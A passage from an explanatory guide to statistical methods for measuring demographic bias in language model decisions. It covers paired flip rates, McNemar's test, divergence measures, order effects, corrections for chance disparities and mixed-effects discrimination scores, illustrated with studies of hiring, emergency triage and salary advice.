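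unpaired standard error = √[w(1 − w) / n + m(1 − m) / n] = 4.7 points

Ignoring the pairing would make the 5-point gap look much less certain than it is. Even with the pairing, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 10.3 points, so it just includes zero.

An exact test gives the same verdict. If gender had no systematic effect, each flip would be equally likely to favor the woman or the man, like the toss of a coin. The probability that 30 tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 10 is about 0.10, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The 170 pairs with matching answers play no part in this test. For larger samples, researchers often use an approximation called McNemar's test:

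χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 81 / 30 = 2.7

This also gives a p-value of about 0.10. Both tests measure only whether flips go more often in one direction than the other. If the flips were evenly split, such as 15 each way, neither test would show a significant difference, however many answers had changed.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied McNemar's test to 48,048 pairs of invented job applicants per model. The two applicants in each pair had the same race, education and work history but a man's or a woman's name, and the model decided separately whether to give each a phone interview. Four of the 13 models show how loosely flips and gaps are related:

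| Model | Only the man advanced | Only the woman advanced | Flip rate | Women's rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,750 | 827 | 5.4% | −1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,137 | 3,926 | 10.5% | +5.80 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 597 | 1,484 | 4.3% | +1.85 points |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1,873 | 1,886 | 7.8% | +0.03 points |

Gemini flipped its answer nearly twice as often as GPT-4o-mini, but it flipped almost equally often in each direction. Gao and colleagues did not rerun identical prompts, so some of these flips are probably noise.

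McNemar's test also assumes that pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues used each job posting in several pairs. So they resampled whole postings, as Wang and colleagues did with scenarios, and none of their main conclusions changed.

GPT-4o-mini favors women in this test and men in the salary test by Keita and colleagues. The descriptions in the salary test may explain part of the contrast. A model could also select women for interviews more often and still predict lower salaries for them, so a signed difference on one outcome does not measure its overall bias for or against a group.

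### Using the model's answer probabilities

A model can be less favorable to one person in a pair even when it gives both the same answer. If the probability of "yes" is 95% for the woman and 85% for the man, a model that always gives its most likely answer will output "yes" for both, and the flip rate will not capture the difference.

If the model's developer makes the probabilities available, the researcher can compare them directly. Let P(k) be the probability of answer k for one persona and Q(k) its probability for the other. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL) adds up over all possible answers:

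KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log₂[P(k) / Q(k)]

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two, M = (P + Q) / 2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL and JSD are both zero when the probabilities are identical. In the 95% and 85% example, KL is 0.073 if the woman's probabilities come first and 0.101 if the man's do, while JSD is 0.021 either way. JSD cannot exceed 1, but KL has no upper limit and is infinite if the model might give one persona an answer it would never give the other.

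Yang and colleagues recommend these two measures because they detect small shifts that the flip rate misses. But neither shows which persona benefits. Swapping the man's 85% and the woman's 95% would leave JSD unchanged. A value such as 0.021 is also hard to translate into effects on people.

To recover the direction, Yang and colleagues use a regression. They start from a text about a man or a woman, swap the gender, and record the change in the model's output:

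change = β × d + error

Here d is +1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male. A negative β means presenting someone as a woman lowers the score. With the equation in this form, the usual least-squares estimate of β is the mean signed pair difference, woman minus man. The regression is more useful when the researcher adds other variables, such as the model's answer to the original text. Like any average, β can be zero when large effects in opposite directions cancel.

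Yang and colleagues tried this on 4,472 short professional biographies, asking Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording the biography did. But β was about −0.5 in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of "professor" divided by the probability of "nurse". Making the person female therefore multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6.

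If the model had given "professor" a probability of 50%, the shift would have lowered it to 38%. But for most of these biographies, the probability was far from 50%. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, and at a log-odds of 15 the probability is almost 100% with or without the shift. So the bias is consistent but changes few answers here. It would matter more for biographies that leave the profession unclear.

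### Flips and direction in emergency triage

*EQUITRIAGE*, a study from May 2026, reports flip rates and directional ratios for five models. Its cases come from the records of a Boston emergency department, with invented first names. The models rated each patient's urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent), at a temperature of zero. A flip is any difference in rating within one of the 9,346 gender-swapped pairs. The directional ratio is the number of flips in which the model rated the woman less urgent, divided by the number in which it rated the man less urgent.

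The study also included a blinded version, with the name, gender and age removed. The net difference in the table below is calculated from the flip rate and the ratio using the earlier formula. A positive number means the model rated the woman as less urgent more often than it did the man.

| Model | Flip rate | Directional ratio (95% interval) | Net difference | Flip rate, blinded | Ratio, blinded |
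|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | +4.4 points | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | +1.7 points | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | +0.5 points | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | −0.5 points | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | −1.8 points | 63.5% | 0.99 |

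Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate, but its flips were nearly balanced, with slightly more against men. DeepSeek flipped about a quarter as often, but it rated the woman as less urgent more than twice as often as the man. Ranking the models by flip rate would put Nemotron first and would not show that DeepSeek has the largest gap between women and men.

The ratio can also mislead. Nemotron and Mistral share a ratio of 0.92, but Nemotron has more than three times as many flips, so its net difference is more than three times as large. *EQUITRIAGE* describes Nemotron's tilt against men as small relative to its flips, but in number of patients, that tilt is about as large as Gemini's tilt against women.

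The study's noise-floor check covered only Gemini, which changed its rating in 2 of 499 repeated cases, or 0.4%. The check used a different hosting service from the main test.

Blinding removes the name, gender and age, so the two halves of a pair become the same text and any remaining flips are noise. Gemini's flip rate fell to 0.5%, in line with the direct check, and GPT-4.1-Nano's fell by half. But DeepSeek and Mistral changed their ratings about as often on identical text as they did when the gender changed, and Nemotron changed its ratings slightly more often on identical text.

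*EQUITRIAGE* concludes that all five models are sensitive to gender beyond chance because each exceeded a 5% flip rate, the limit the researchers set in advance for random variation. The blinded results support that conclusion for only two of the flip rates. The comparison is imperfect, since a model that isn't given the patient's age may be less certain and therefore noisier, but a 12% flip rate is weak evidence of gender sensitivity if the model also flips 12% of the time on identical text.

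DeepSeek's bias is still real. Blinding barely changed its flip rate, but the flips went from 2.15 to 1 against women to an even split. The invented example has the same pattern, with 20 and 10 flips in one case and 15 and 15 in the other. DeepSeek was the most biased of the five models, but an auditor who only checked whether the flip rate exceeded the noise floor would have cleared it.

The overall ratio also does not show where the bias is concentrated. Among patients with chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. Gemini's ratio was 4.83 for chest pain and rose with age, from 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 to 2.13 for those 65 and over.

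Instructing the models to ignore demographics lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 while its flip rate stayed at 11.7%. The same instruction tripled Mistral's flip rate to 34.3% and raised GPT-4.1-Nano's to 38.1%. *EQUITRIAGE* interprets these increases as greater sensitivity to gender, but they could equally be noise, since the study did not rerun identical prompts with that instruction.

### Separating the name from the gender word

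The main test changes the patient's name and stated gender together. For DeepSeek and Gemini, *EQUITRIAGE* also changes them one at a time. In one version, "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". In another, Keisha becomes Aaliyah and is still female.

| What changes | DeepSeek flip rate | DeepSeek ratio | Gemini flip rate | Gemini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender word | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
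| Gender word only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only, same gender | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

DeepSeek's bias appears even when only the gender word changes, while Gemini's appears only when the name changes too. In the study's interpretation, the same bias has different causes in the two models, so a remedy that works for one may fail for the other.

This is plausible but not established. Replacing Keisha with Aaliyah tests whether the model reacts to individual names, not to the gender a name suggests. Testing for gender would require changing Keisha to DeShawn but keeping the word "female". Oddly, Gemini also flipped more often when one cue changed than when both did. *EQUITRIAGE* suggests that a matching name and gender word make the model's answers more stable. But the researchers ran Gemini's single-cue tests through the other hosting service, which may account for some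 of the extra flips.

A final version removed the name and gender but kept the age. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25 for this version and 1.00 when age was removed as well, so the study attributes the remaining bias to age. But the two ratios are not comparable, because the 1.25 comes from comparing each blinded case with its original, which still stated the patient's gender, while the 1.00 comes from comparing two blinded texts.

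### One persona per prompt, or both together

In all the tests above, each prompt describes one person. A researcher can also describe both people in a single prompt and ask the model to choose between them. This format produces no flips to count, so the result is the share of choices that go to each group. An unbiased model should choose each group half the time.

Asking a model to choose between two matched candidates can give quite different results from asking it to rate each one alone. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two résumés for the same profession, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and each model significantly favored women. When Rozado asked the same models to rate each résumé alone from 1 to 10, the women's average was only 0.09 standard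 deviations higher. This difference was detectable with all the models pooled, but not in any single model.

Rozado's significance test for the choices treats the women's and men's shares as independent samples, although every choice of a woman is also a rejection of a man. Comparing the women's share with 50% gives a z-score of about 24, not the reported 34. With more than 30,000 choices, the overall result is significant either way, but the same error could change the conclusion for individual models with results close to the significance threshold.

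*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) extends the side-by-side test to 24 other decisions, half favorable to the person chosen and half unfavorable. Twenty models chose the woman 56.4% of the time for favorable outcomes such as promotions and loans, but 48.7% of the time for unfavorable ones such as layoffs and evictions. A general habit of naming the woman therefore can't explain the first figure. If the models generally preferred women, they should also have picked men for the unfavorable outcomes, but they did so only slightly more than half the time.

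### Order effects and counterbalancing

In a side-by-side prompt, one candidate has to come first, and the order can affect the model's choice. In the hiring study, the models chose the first résumé 63.5% of the time, a stronger preference than the one they showed for women. If the woman's résumé had always come first, this order effect would have looked like a large gender bias.

Rozado controlled for position bias by *counterbalancing*, or arranging the prompts so that position favors each group equally often. The model received each pair of résumés twice in the same order, with the names swapped the second time. The woman therefore appeared once in each position and once with each résumé. A model that always picks the first candidate would choose the woman exactly 50% of the time.

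In another part of the study, which omitted this step, Rozado replaced every man's name with "Candidate A" and every woman's with "Candidate B", so the models had no information about gender. They chose the "men" 52.3% of the time because many of them selected label A more often than B. When Rozado alternated the labels between men and women, the difference disappeared.

Counterbalancing removes the effect of position from the average but not from the individual choices. Whenever position decides the outcome, the woman and the man win once each, which pulls the overall result towards 50% and can hide a gender preference. If the model picks the first résumé both times, the researcher can't tell whether the résumé itself or its position determined the choice. Separating the two requires four runs per pair, with both assignments of names in both orders.

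Order can affect ratings too, if both people appear in the same prompt. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o's evaluations shifted modestly depending on whether the man or the woman came first, but Claude's and the human participants' did not.

Newer models are less affected by order, at least on questions with a right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct option of multiple-choice questions between positions A and D. Accuracy varied by 20.7 percentage points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and by 4.4 for GPT-5.2, averaged over four ways of prompting. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected.

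This may not carry over to bias tests. When two candidates are equally qualified, there is no right answer to reason toward, so the model can still choose by position. In Rozado's hiring study, three of the four reasoning models still favored the candidate listed first and the fourth favored the one listed second, though all four models are now old.

### Why the two formats disagree

One explanation is that the side-by-side format reveals preferences that separate ratings are too coarse to show. A scale from 1 to 10 produces many ties, and a slight preference may never change the score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found this when models scored answer quality. It examined 3,662 pairs of answers that had received equal scores even though one was better. When asked to compare the answers directly, the model picked a winner 97.9% of the time, and its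 accuracy was 78.5%.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found that a forced choice can also create a disparity. They had nine models compare résumés that hinted at the applicant's ethnic background through activities and interests. When the prompt forbade ties, the models mostly chose whichever candidate came first, and they selected minority candidates at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of comparisons a tie, and the disparity, which Chen and Xiao call spurious, disappeared. They tested ethnicity in fairly small models, so it is unclear whether allowing ties would also remove larger models' preference for women.

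The preference for women also appears when models evaluate applicants one at a time rather than side by side. In tests by Gao and colleagues, 10 of the 12 models released since 2024 significantly favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points. A tiny preference can change a yes-or-no decision when an applicant is close to the cutoff, and nearly 50,000 pairs per model are enough to detect this effect.

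The better format is the one that matches how people will use the model. If an employer uses it to screen applicants one by one, a preference that appears only in direct comparisons will not affect those applicants. If the employer asks it to pick one of two finalists, any preference that breaks a tie decides who gets the job, even if that preference is an artifact of the format.

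## Averaging answers for each attribute value and comparing groups

Comparing group averages extends easily to three or more groups. It also works when the prompts do not come in matched pairs, as when the cue is a real person's earlier conversation.

Suppose a researcher asks Q questions, signals each attribute value with C cues (five women's names and five men's names, for example) and runs every prompt R times. Averaging the R runs gives a score for each prompt. Averaging those scores over the C cues gives a score for each question, and averaging over the Q questions gives the group mean:

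mean(g) = (1/Q) Σ_q (1/C) Σ_c (1/R) Σ_r score(g, q, c, r)

If no answers are missing, pooling all Q × C × R answers gives the same mean as averaging in steps. If some are missing, the two methods differ because averaging in steps gives every question equal weight, while pooling gives more weight to questions with more valid answers.

When both groups face the same questions, the gap between their means is the mean signed pair difference:

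mean(women) − mean(men) = (1/Q) Σ_q [score(women, q) − score(men, q)]

This equality fails when the valid answers for the two groups cover different questions. Suppose a model says "yes" 90% of the time on one set of 100 questions and 30% of the time on another 100, with no difference between women and men. If the model then refuses to answer half of the second set when the user is a woman, and the researcher drops the refusals, the women's rate of "yes" rises to 70% (105 of 150) while the men's stays at 60% (120 of 200). This 10-point gap appears even though the model treats women and men equally in every pair of valid answers.

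Keeping only the questions with a valid answer for both groups removes the false gap, but it also hides that the model refused women 50 times and never refused men, so the refusal rate is worth reporting as a separate outcome. A few missing answers have little effect, because losing 1% of a group's answers can shift its rate of "yes" by at most one percentage point. Weeber and colleagues discarded an average of 0.98% of their answers as invalid.

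### Differences, ratios and reference groups

With two groups, there is one gap to report. With more, the researcher has to choose a summary, and the choice affects how large the bias looks. Suppose four groups, A to D, receive favorable answers 72%, 70%, 69% and 61% of the time:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from a reference group | Each group's mean minus A's | −2, −3 and −11 points |
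| Ratio to a reference group | Each group's mean divided by A's | 0.97, 0.96 and 0.85 |
| Difference from the overall mean | Each group's mean minus 68% | +4, +2, +1 and −7 points |
| Average gap between two groups | Mean absolute difference over all six pairs | 5.7 points |
| Standard deviation between groups | √[Σ (group mean − overall mean)² / (K − 1)], for K groups | 4.8 points |
| Largest minus smallest | 72% − 61% | 11 points |

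In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, published before ChatGPT's release, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology, found 26 measures that met their criteria, and sorted 22 of them into three types. *Pairwise* measures average the gaps between groups taken two at a time. *Background* measures compare each group with a reference, which can be a privileged group or the whole dataset. *Multi-group* measures, such as the largest value minus the smallest, compare all the groups at once. Each type can use either group averages or versions of the same sentence, which corresponds to the division between group measures and pair measures.

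The overall mean is a slightly awkward reference because it includes the group being compared. With two groups of equal size, each group's distance from the mean is half the gap between them, so a 10-point difference between women and men becomes 5 points. Some measures also add up the distances from the mean without dividing by the number of groups, which makes an attribute with many values look more biased than one with few. In the example, the sum is 14 points and the average is 3.5. Czarnowska and colleagues found that two influential measures omit this division. They also recommend publishing the result for every group. The average of 3.5 points doesn't show that most of the problem is in group D.

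In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a ratio test for hiring called the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, they would generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. All four groups in the example pass, since the lowest ratio is 0.85.

A ratio depends on which outcome the researcher counts. If a model approves 99% of one group's applications and 98% of another's, the ratio of approval rates is 0.99, but the second group's rejection rate is twice as high. Czarnowska and colleagues warn that ratios exaggerate small gaps between low rates and are hard to interpret without the rates themselves. A flawed test also distorts the ratio. Chen and Xiao's ratio of 0.39 would fail the four-fifths rule, but it was spurious because the test did not allow ties.

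### Opposite gaps that cancel

Suppose a model recommends seeing a doctor 10 percentage points more often to women than to men when the symptom is pain, and 10 points less often when it is fatigue. With equal numbers of questions on each symptom, the average gap is zero. If three quarters of the questions are about pain, the average gap is +5 points. The model is the same in both cases, so the average gap depends partly on the mix of questions the researcher chose.

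Reporting each topic separately would reveal these two gaps, but not opposite gaps within a topic. To detect those, the researcher needs the gap on each question and a way to tell real variation from noise, because chance alone will make some gaps positive and others negative.

### Gaps that appear by chance

Largest minus smallest has the reverse problem, as it tends to show a gap where none exists. Suppose a model's true rate of "yes" is 70% for each of four groups, and the researcher collects 100 independent answers per group. The standard error of each group's rate is:

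standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 4.6 percentage points

One of the four groups will be highest by luck and another lowest. For four roughly bell-shaped estimates, the expected distance between them is 2.06 standard errors, or about 9 points. The expected gap grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the number of answers:

| Answers per group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
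| 100 | 5.2 points | 9.4 points | 14.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |

A researcher who compares ten age groups and two genders, with 100 answers per group, should therefore expect the measured bias for age to be almost three times that for gender, even if the model ignores both.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that six measures, including largest minus smallest and the variance between groups (the square of the standard deviation), overstate disparities in this way. They proved this mathematically for some of the measures and demonstrated it by simulation for all six. It happens because the measures ignore direction, so errors that push a group above or below the average both add to the measured disparity instead of canceling out.

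For the variance, the excess has a simple form:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the group means

Lum and colleagues therefore estimate the squared standard errors and subtract their average:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

If the result is negative, they set it to zero. In the example with rates of 72%, 70%, 69% and 61%, the observed variance is 23.3 squared percentage points. With 100 answers per group, the average squared standard error is 21.6, which leaves 1.7. The standard deviation between groups drops from 4.8 points to 1.3, so nearly all of the apparent disparity could be due to chance. With 1,000 answers per group, the standard deviation would drop only to 4.6 points. Applying the same subtraction to the gaps on individual questions can help check whether an average of zero hides real gaps in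 opposite directions.

A confidence interval for the variance needs further care. Researchers often use the *bootstrap*, which means drawing new samples at random from the existing answers, with replacement, and recalculating the measure each time. But each new sample adds its own noise to the noise already in the data, so even the corrected variance comes out too high. Lum and colleagues subtract both amounts. For a yes-or-no outcome with n answers in a group and a rate of Y* in the new sample, the quantity to subtract is the average over the groups of:

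2Y*(1 − Y*)/n − Y*(1 − Y*)/n²

In simulations of 100 groups with identical true performance and about 50 people in each, the 95% intervals for the uncorrected variance never contained the true variance of zero, while the double-corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time. When the groups' true performance differed, the uncorrected intervals contained the true variance in 10% to 15% of simulations and the double-corrected ones in 93% to 95%.

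The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then measured how often it correctly identified high earners of different races and ages. The uncorrected intervals indicated definite disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero, partly because some groups were tiny (the oldest made up 0.1% of the test data).

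This method corrects the variance but not the gap between the largest and smallest means. To judge that gap, a researcher can repeatedly shuffle the group labels at random among the answers to each question, recalculate the gap each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed gap.

### Testing several groups at once

The traditional test for several groups is *one-way analysis of variance* (ANOVA). It compares the variation between the group means with the variation among answers within the groups. For K groups and N answers in total, with n_g answers in group g, the test statistic is:

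F = [Σ_g n_g (mean_g − overall mean)² / (K − 1)] / [Σ_g Σ_i (score_gi − mean_g)² / (N − K)]

If the groups have the same true mean, F should be close to 1. In the four-group example with 100 answers each, F is 1.07 and the p-value is about 0.36, so the 11-point gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups could easily arise by chance. With 1,000 answers each, F would be 10.8 and the p-value far below 0.001.

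A significant F shows that at least one group differs but not which one. Researchers often follow it with the *Tukey-Kramer test*, which compares every pair of groups. Let W be the denominator of F. For groups g and h, the test calculates:

q = |mean_g − mean_h| / √[(W / 2) × (1/n_g + 1/n_h)]

It then compares q with the gaps that chance would produce between the largest and smallest of K observed averages if the true means were equal. This accounts for the inflation described above. In the example, two groups must differ by about 17 points to be significantly different at the 5% level, compared with 13 points if the researcher had planned from the start to compare only those two groups.

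ANOVA and the Tukey-Kramer test both assume that answers are independent, but answers to the same question are not. Ignoring this can lead the tests to find group differences that don't exist or miss ones that do.

A one-way ANOVA can miss a real gap because, like the unpaired standard error, it counts the variation between questions as noise. *Repeated-measures ANOVA* removes this variation. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses it to compare several models on the same questions, and notes that with only two models it is equivalent to a paired t-test. The same mathematics applies to comparing several personas.

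The opposite error is to count repeated answers as new evidence. If a model answers one question 100 times, the researcher learns a great deal about that question but little about others like it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which adjust for the similarity among related answers. If all the answers in a cluster always agree, the cluster counts as a single observation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, includes this adjustment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead, and cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual confidence intervals for studies with fewer than a few hundred data points.

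Answers also cluster by cue. In their comparison of six kinds of cue, Weeber and colleagues ran a one-way ANOVA and the Tukey-Kramer test with each valid answer from each model as a separate observation. For a topic with 100 questions, each persona has up to 10,500 answers per kind of cue (100 questions × five versions of the cue × three runs × seven models). But when the cue was an earlier conversation, all of these answers came from only five conversations.

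Suppose the average answer has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across conversations with people from the same group. The gap between two groups then has a standard error of at least 5 × √(2/5) = 3.2 points, however many questions the researcher asks. Treating the 10,500 answers as independent would give a standard error of at most 0.7 points. A significant result from a test that assumes independence may therefore reflect the particular conversations chosen and not the groups.

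In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) avoid this mistake. They average the answers to all 50 questions on a topic for each conversation, then average over each participant's conversations before running the ANOVA. Each person contributes one number, so the sample size is the number of people.

### The discrimination score

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* introduced an influential group measure in 2023. It starts from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no", rescaled to add up to 1, and converts the result to log-odds:

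p = p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The *discrimination score* for an attribute value is its average effect on these log-odds, relative to a 60-year-old white man. Zero means no difference, and a positive score means more favorable decisions. If the probability of a "yes" is 50% for the reference person, a score of +1.0 corresponds to a probability of 73%.

The researchers chose log-odds because probabilities leave little room for change near 0% and 100%. If the reference person has a 95% chance of a "yes", no one else's chance can be more than 5 points higher. An increase of 1.0 in log-odds is the same size anywhere on the log-odds scale, and here it moves the probability from 95% to 98%.

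They estimated the scores with a *mixed-effects model*:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

Here y contains the log-odds for all the prompts, and X records the age, race and gender in each one. The *fixed effects* β are the discrimination scores. Z records which of the 70 decisions each prompt is about, and the *random effects* u measure how far each decision departs from the average, both in how likely the language model is to answer "yes" and in how it treats each group. ε is the remaining noise. Because the statistical model estimates a separate departure for each decision, it can reveal opposite gaps that would cancel in the average. There was little cancellation here, since Claude 2.0 scored Black people above white people in almost all of the decisions, and treated older people the same as younger ones or worse.

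The average scores for Claude 2.0 were positive for women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups, and negative for people over 60. The scores were closer to zero when the prompt implied race and gender through names than when it stated them. Christian and Mazor later found uncontrolled differences between most of these prompts, which makes the individual scores doubtful, especially for age.

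Every combination of age, race and gender appeared with every decision, so the design was balanced and the mixed model was not essential. The researchers confirmed that subtracting the average log-odds for the reference person gave very similar scores and error bars. A mixed model is more useful for unbalanced data, such as real conversations.

Averaging log-odds can let a change near certainty, which affects few decisions, outweigh a change that affects many, a drawback the 2023 study does not discuss. Suppose one attribute value raises the probability of "yes" from 99% to 99.9% on one question and lowers it from 60% to 40% on another. The log-odds rise by 2.3 and fall by 0.8, for an average of about +0.75, which looks like discrimination in the group's favor. But the average probability has fallen by almost 10 percentage points. The average difference in probability is therefore a useful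 check on the score.

### Gaps between users in real conversations

Kearney and colleagues used mixed models on a much larger scale. They took 8,011 real conversations with various chatbots and added each of their more than 500 questions about medicine, law, politics, benefits or salaries to the end of every conversation, one at a time. This made over four million prompts for each of two models, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion). Few of the prompts stated the user's group, so the models could usually infer it only from the conversation.

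Women and men in this dataset had different conversations, so there were no matched pairs. Kearney and colleagues compared each group with a reference group, such as men or White users, and adjusted for other attributes and for the type of conversation. They fitted one statistical model per question to measure what they call sensitivity, and another to all the questions in a field to measure bias in a consistent direction.

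The two analyses give quite different impressions. Llama 3 answered Black and White users significantly differently on just under half of the medical questions, but the largest average gap in recommended salary, for any group and either model, was just over $400. This is partly because gaps on individual questions can cancel out. A large sample can also make a small gap significant. With 4,000 conversations in each of two groups, and answers that vary by about 10 percentage points between conversations, a gap of half a percentage point would be significant.

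Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users and were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for government benefits. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. The two models tended to favor the same groups on medical questions (a correlation of 0.68) and to lean the same way politically (0.81). On legal questions, groups that did better with one model tended to do worse with the other (−0.52), so an audit of one model's legal answers is a poor guide to another's.

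Except on salaries, Kearney and colleagues focused mainly on the direction of the gaps. Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated the test with newer or smaller models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B), added a second set of conversations, and measured the size of the gaps. Where groups differed significantly in recommended salary, the gap between the highest and lowest group averaged $360 and never exceeded $571, less than 1% of a $60,000 salary. For the yes-or-no questions, the average gap ranged from 0.75 percentage points in law to 2.5 in benefits, with a maximum of 4.9. These figures probably overstate the true gaps slightly, because they compare the most extreme groups and leave out differences that were not significant.

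The answers varied far more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000 in salary and 50 percentage points on the other questions. The topic of the earlier conversation was the best predictor of the answer. Users who had discussed luxury travel received higher salary recommendations, and those who had discussed budgets or looking for a job received lower ones. Neplenbroek and colleagues also compared pairs of users. These are the average differences between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two users in a pair:

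| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Same topic** | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| **Different topics** | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds about $180 to the difference, and changing the group adds between $3 and $14.

Topics can still produce gaps between groups because the groups tend to discuss different things. Younger users discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. Neplenbroek and colleagues call topic a proxy for demographics, but accounting for it reduced the influence of the demographic variables by only about 14%. Whether the part explained by topic counts as bias depends on the definition. The model can give younger people lower figures without inferring anyone's age, just as the insurer in Kusner and colleagues' example can overcharge one racial group by charging more for red cars,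 without knowing any driver's race.

### Test accuracy and salary advice

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) found that the same personas made almost no difference on one task and a large difference on another. The personas were defined by sex, ethnicity or migrant status (expatriate, migrant or refugee) and were used with four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B).

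The first task was to answer 1,800 multiple-choice questions, 100 in each of 18 subjects, from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. The researchers compared accuracy for every pair of personas of the same type, which made 720 comparisons. Only five were significant, and only two remained so after correcting for the number of tests. If the personas made no difference, an ideal test at the 5% level would flag about 36 by chance. Finding only five suggests that each comparison had little power. The researchers used McNemar's test, whose exact version cannot give a significant result when fewer than six answers flip between right and wrong.

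The totals of the published scores across all 18 subjects are more convincing. Claude answered 1,203 questions correctly as a woman and 1,202 as a man, and GPT-4o Mini answered 1,263 and 1,256. Two of Claude's differences cancel in its total. It scored 6 points higher as a woman in mathematics and 6 points lower in philosophy, although gaps of that size could easily arise by chance with 100 questions per subject.

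In the salary task, a user applying for a specialist position in Denver asked what salary to negotiate for. Sorokovikova and colleagues varied the field (five options) and the level (junior or senior), and ran each prompt 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between personas, 111 were significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Some recommendations were substantially lower for women than for men, and most were lower for refugees than for expatriates.

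The researchers then combined the characteristics with the highest averages into one persona and those with the lowest into another, and ran the test again with new prompts. The models recommended significantly more to a "male Asian expatriate" than to a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 cases. Running new prompts after choosing the extremes avoids the exaggerated gap that this choice would normally produce.

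Sorokovikova and colleagues conclude that economic advice reveals bias better than tests of knowledge. That is plausible, but the tests also differed in who had the persona. The model had it in the knowledge test ("You are a female"), while the user had it in the salary test. An intermediate experiment suggests that this difference matters. In it, a user of stated sex answered one of the knowledge questions and asked the model whether the answer was correct. Wherever the results for men and women differed significantly, the models accepted the woman's answer more often, even when it was wrong. So knowledge questions can also reveal a consistent bias when the user has the persona.

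The equal-answer assumption is also weaker here than in Kearney and colleagues' salary questions, because the Denver prompt gives only a field and a level, while their questions describe the user's education and experience. A model might infer from "refugee" that the applicant has less local experience, which could legitimately affect the figure, though this would not explain a gap between women and men.

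The two studies' results even differ in direction, since Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women in Kearney and colleagues' test. The studies used different models and job descriptions, and the cue was a whole conversation in one and a plain statement in the other. Tonneau and colleagues calculated the ratio of Black to White users' outcomes for several cues and found that changing only the cue could change both the ratio's size and its direction, even for a single model.

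Sorokovikova and colleagues propose the share of significant comparisons, here 27.8%, as a possible measure of bias. It is a poor measure because it depends on how many times the researcher runs each prompt. With 300 runs instead of 30, many smaller gaps would become significant and the share would rise, even though the model's advice stayed the same. In 2021, Czarnowska and colleagues made the same objection to using significance tests as bias measures. The gap in dollars, with a confidence interval, would not have this problem.

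## Comparing free-text answers with a judge model

Flip rates and average differences need answers that are categories or numbers, but most chatbot answers are free text. If Ashley and Anthony each request a bedtime story, the two stories will differ even if the names had no effect, and neither contains a "yes" or a salary to compare. The researcher first has to turn each text, or each pair of texts, into a number.

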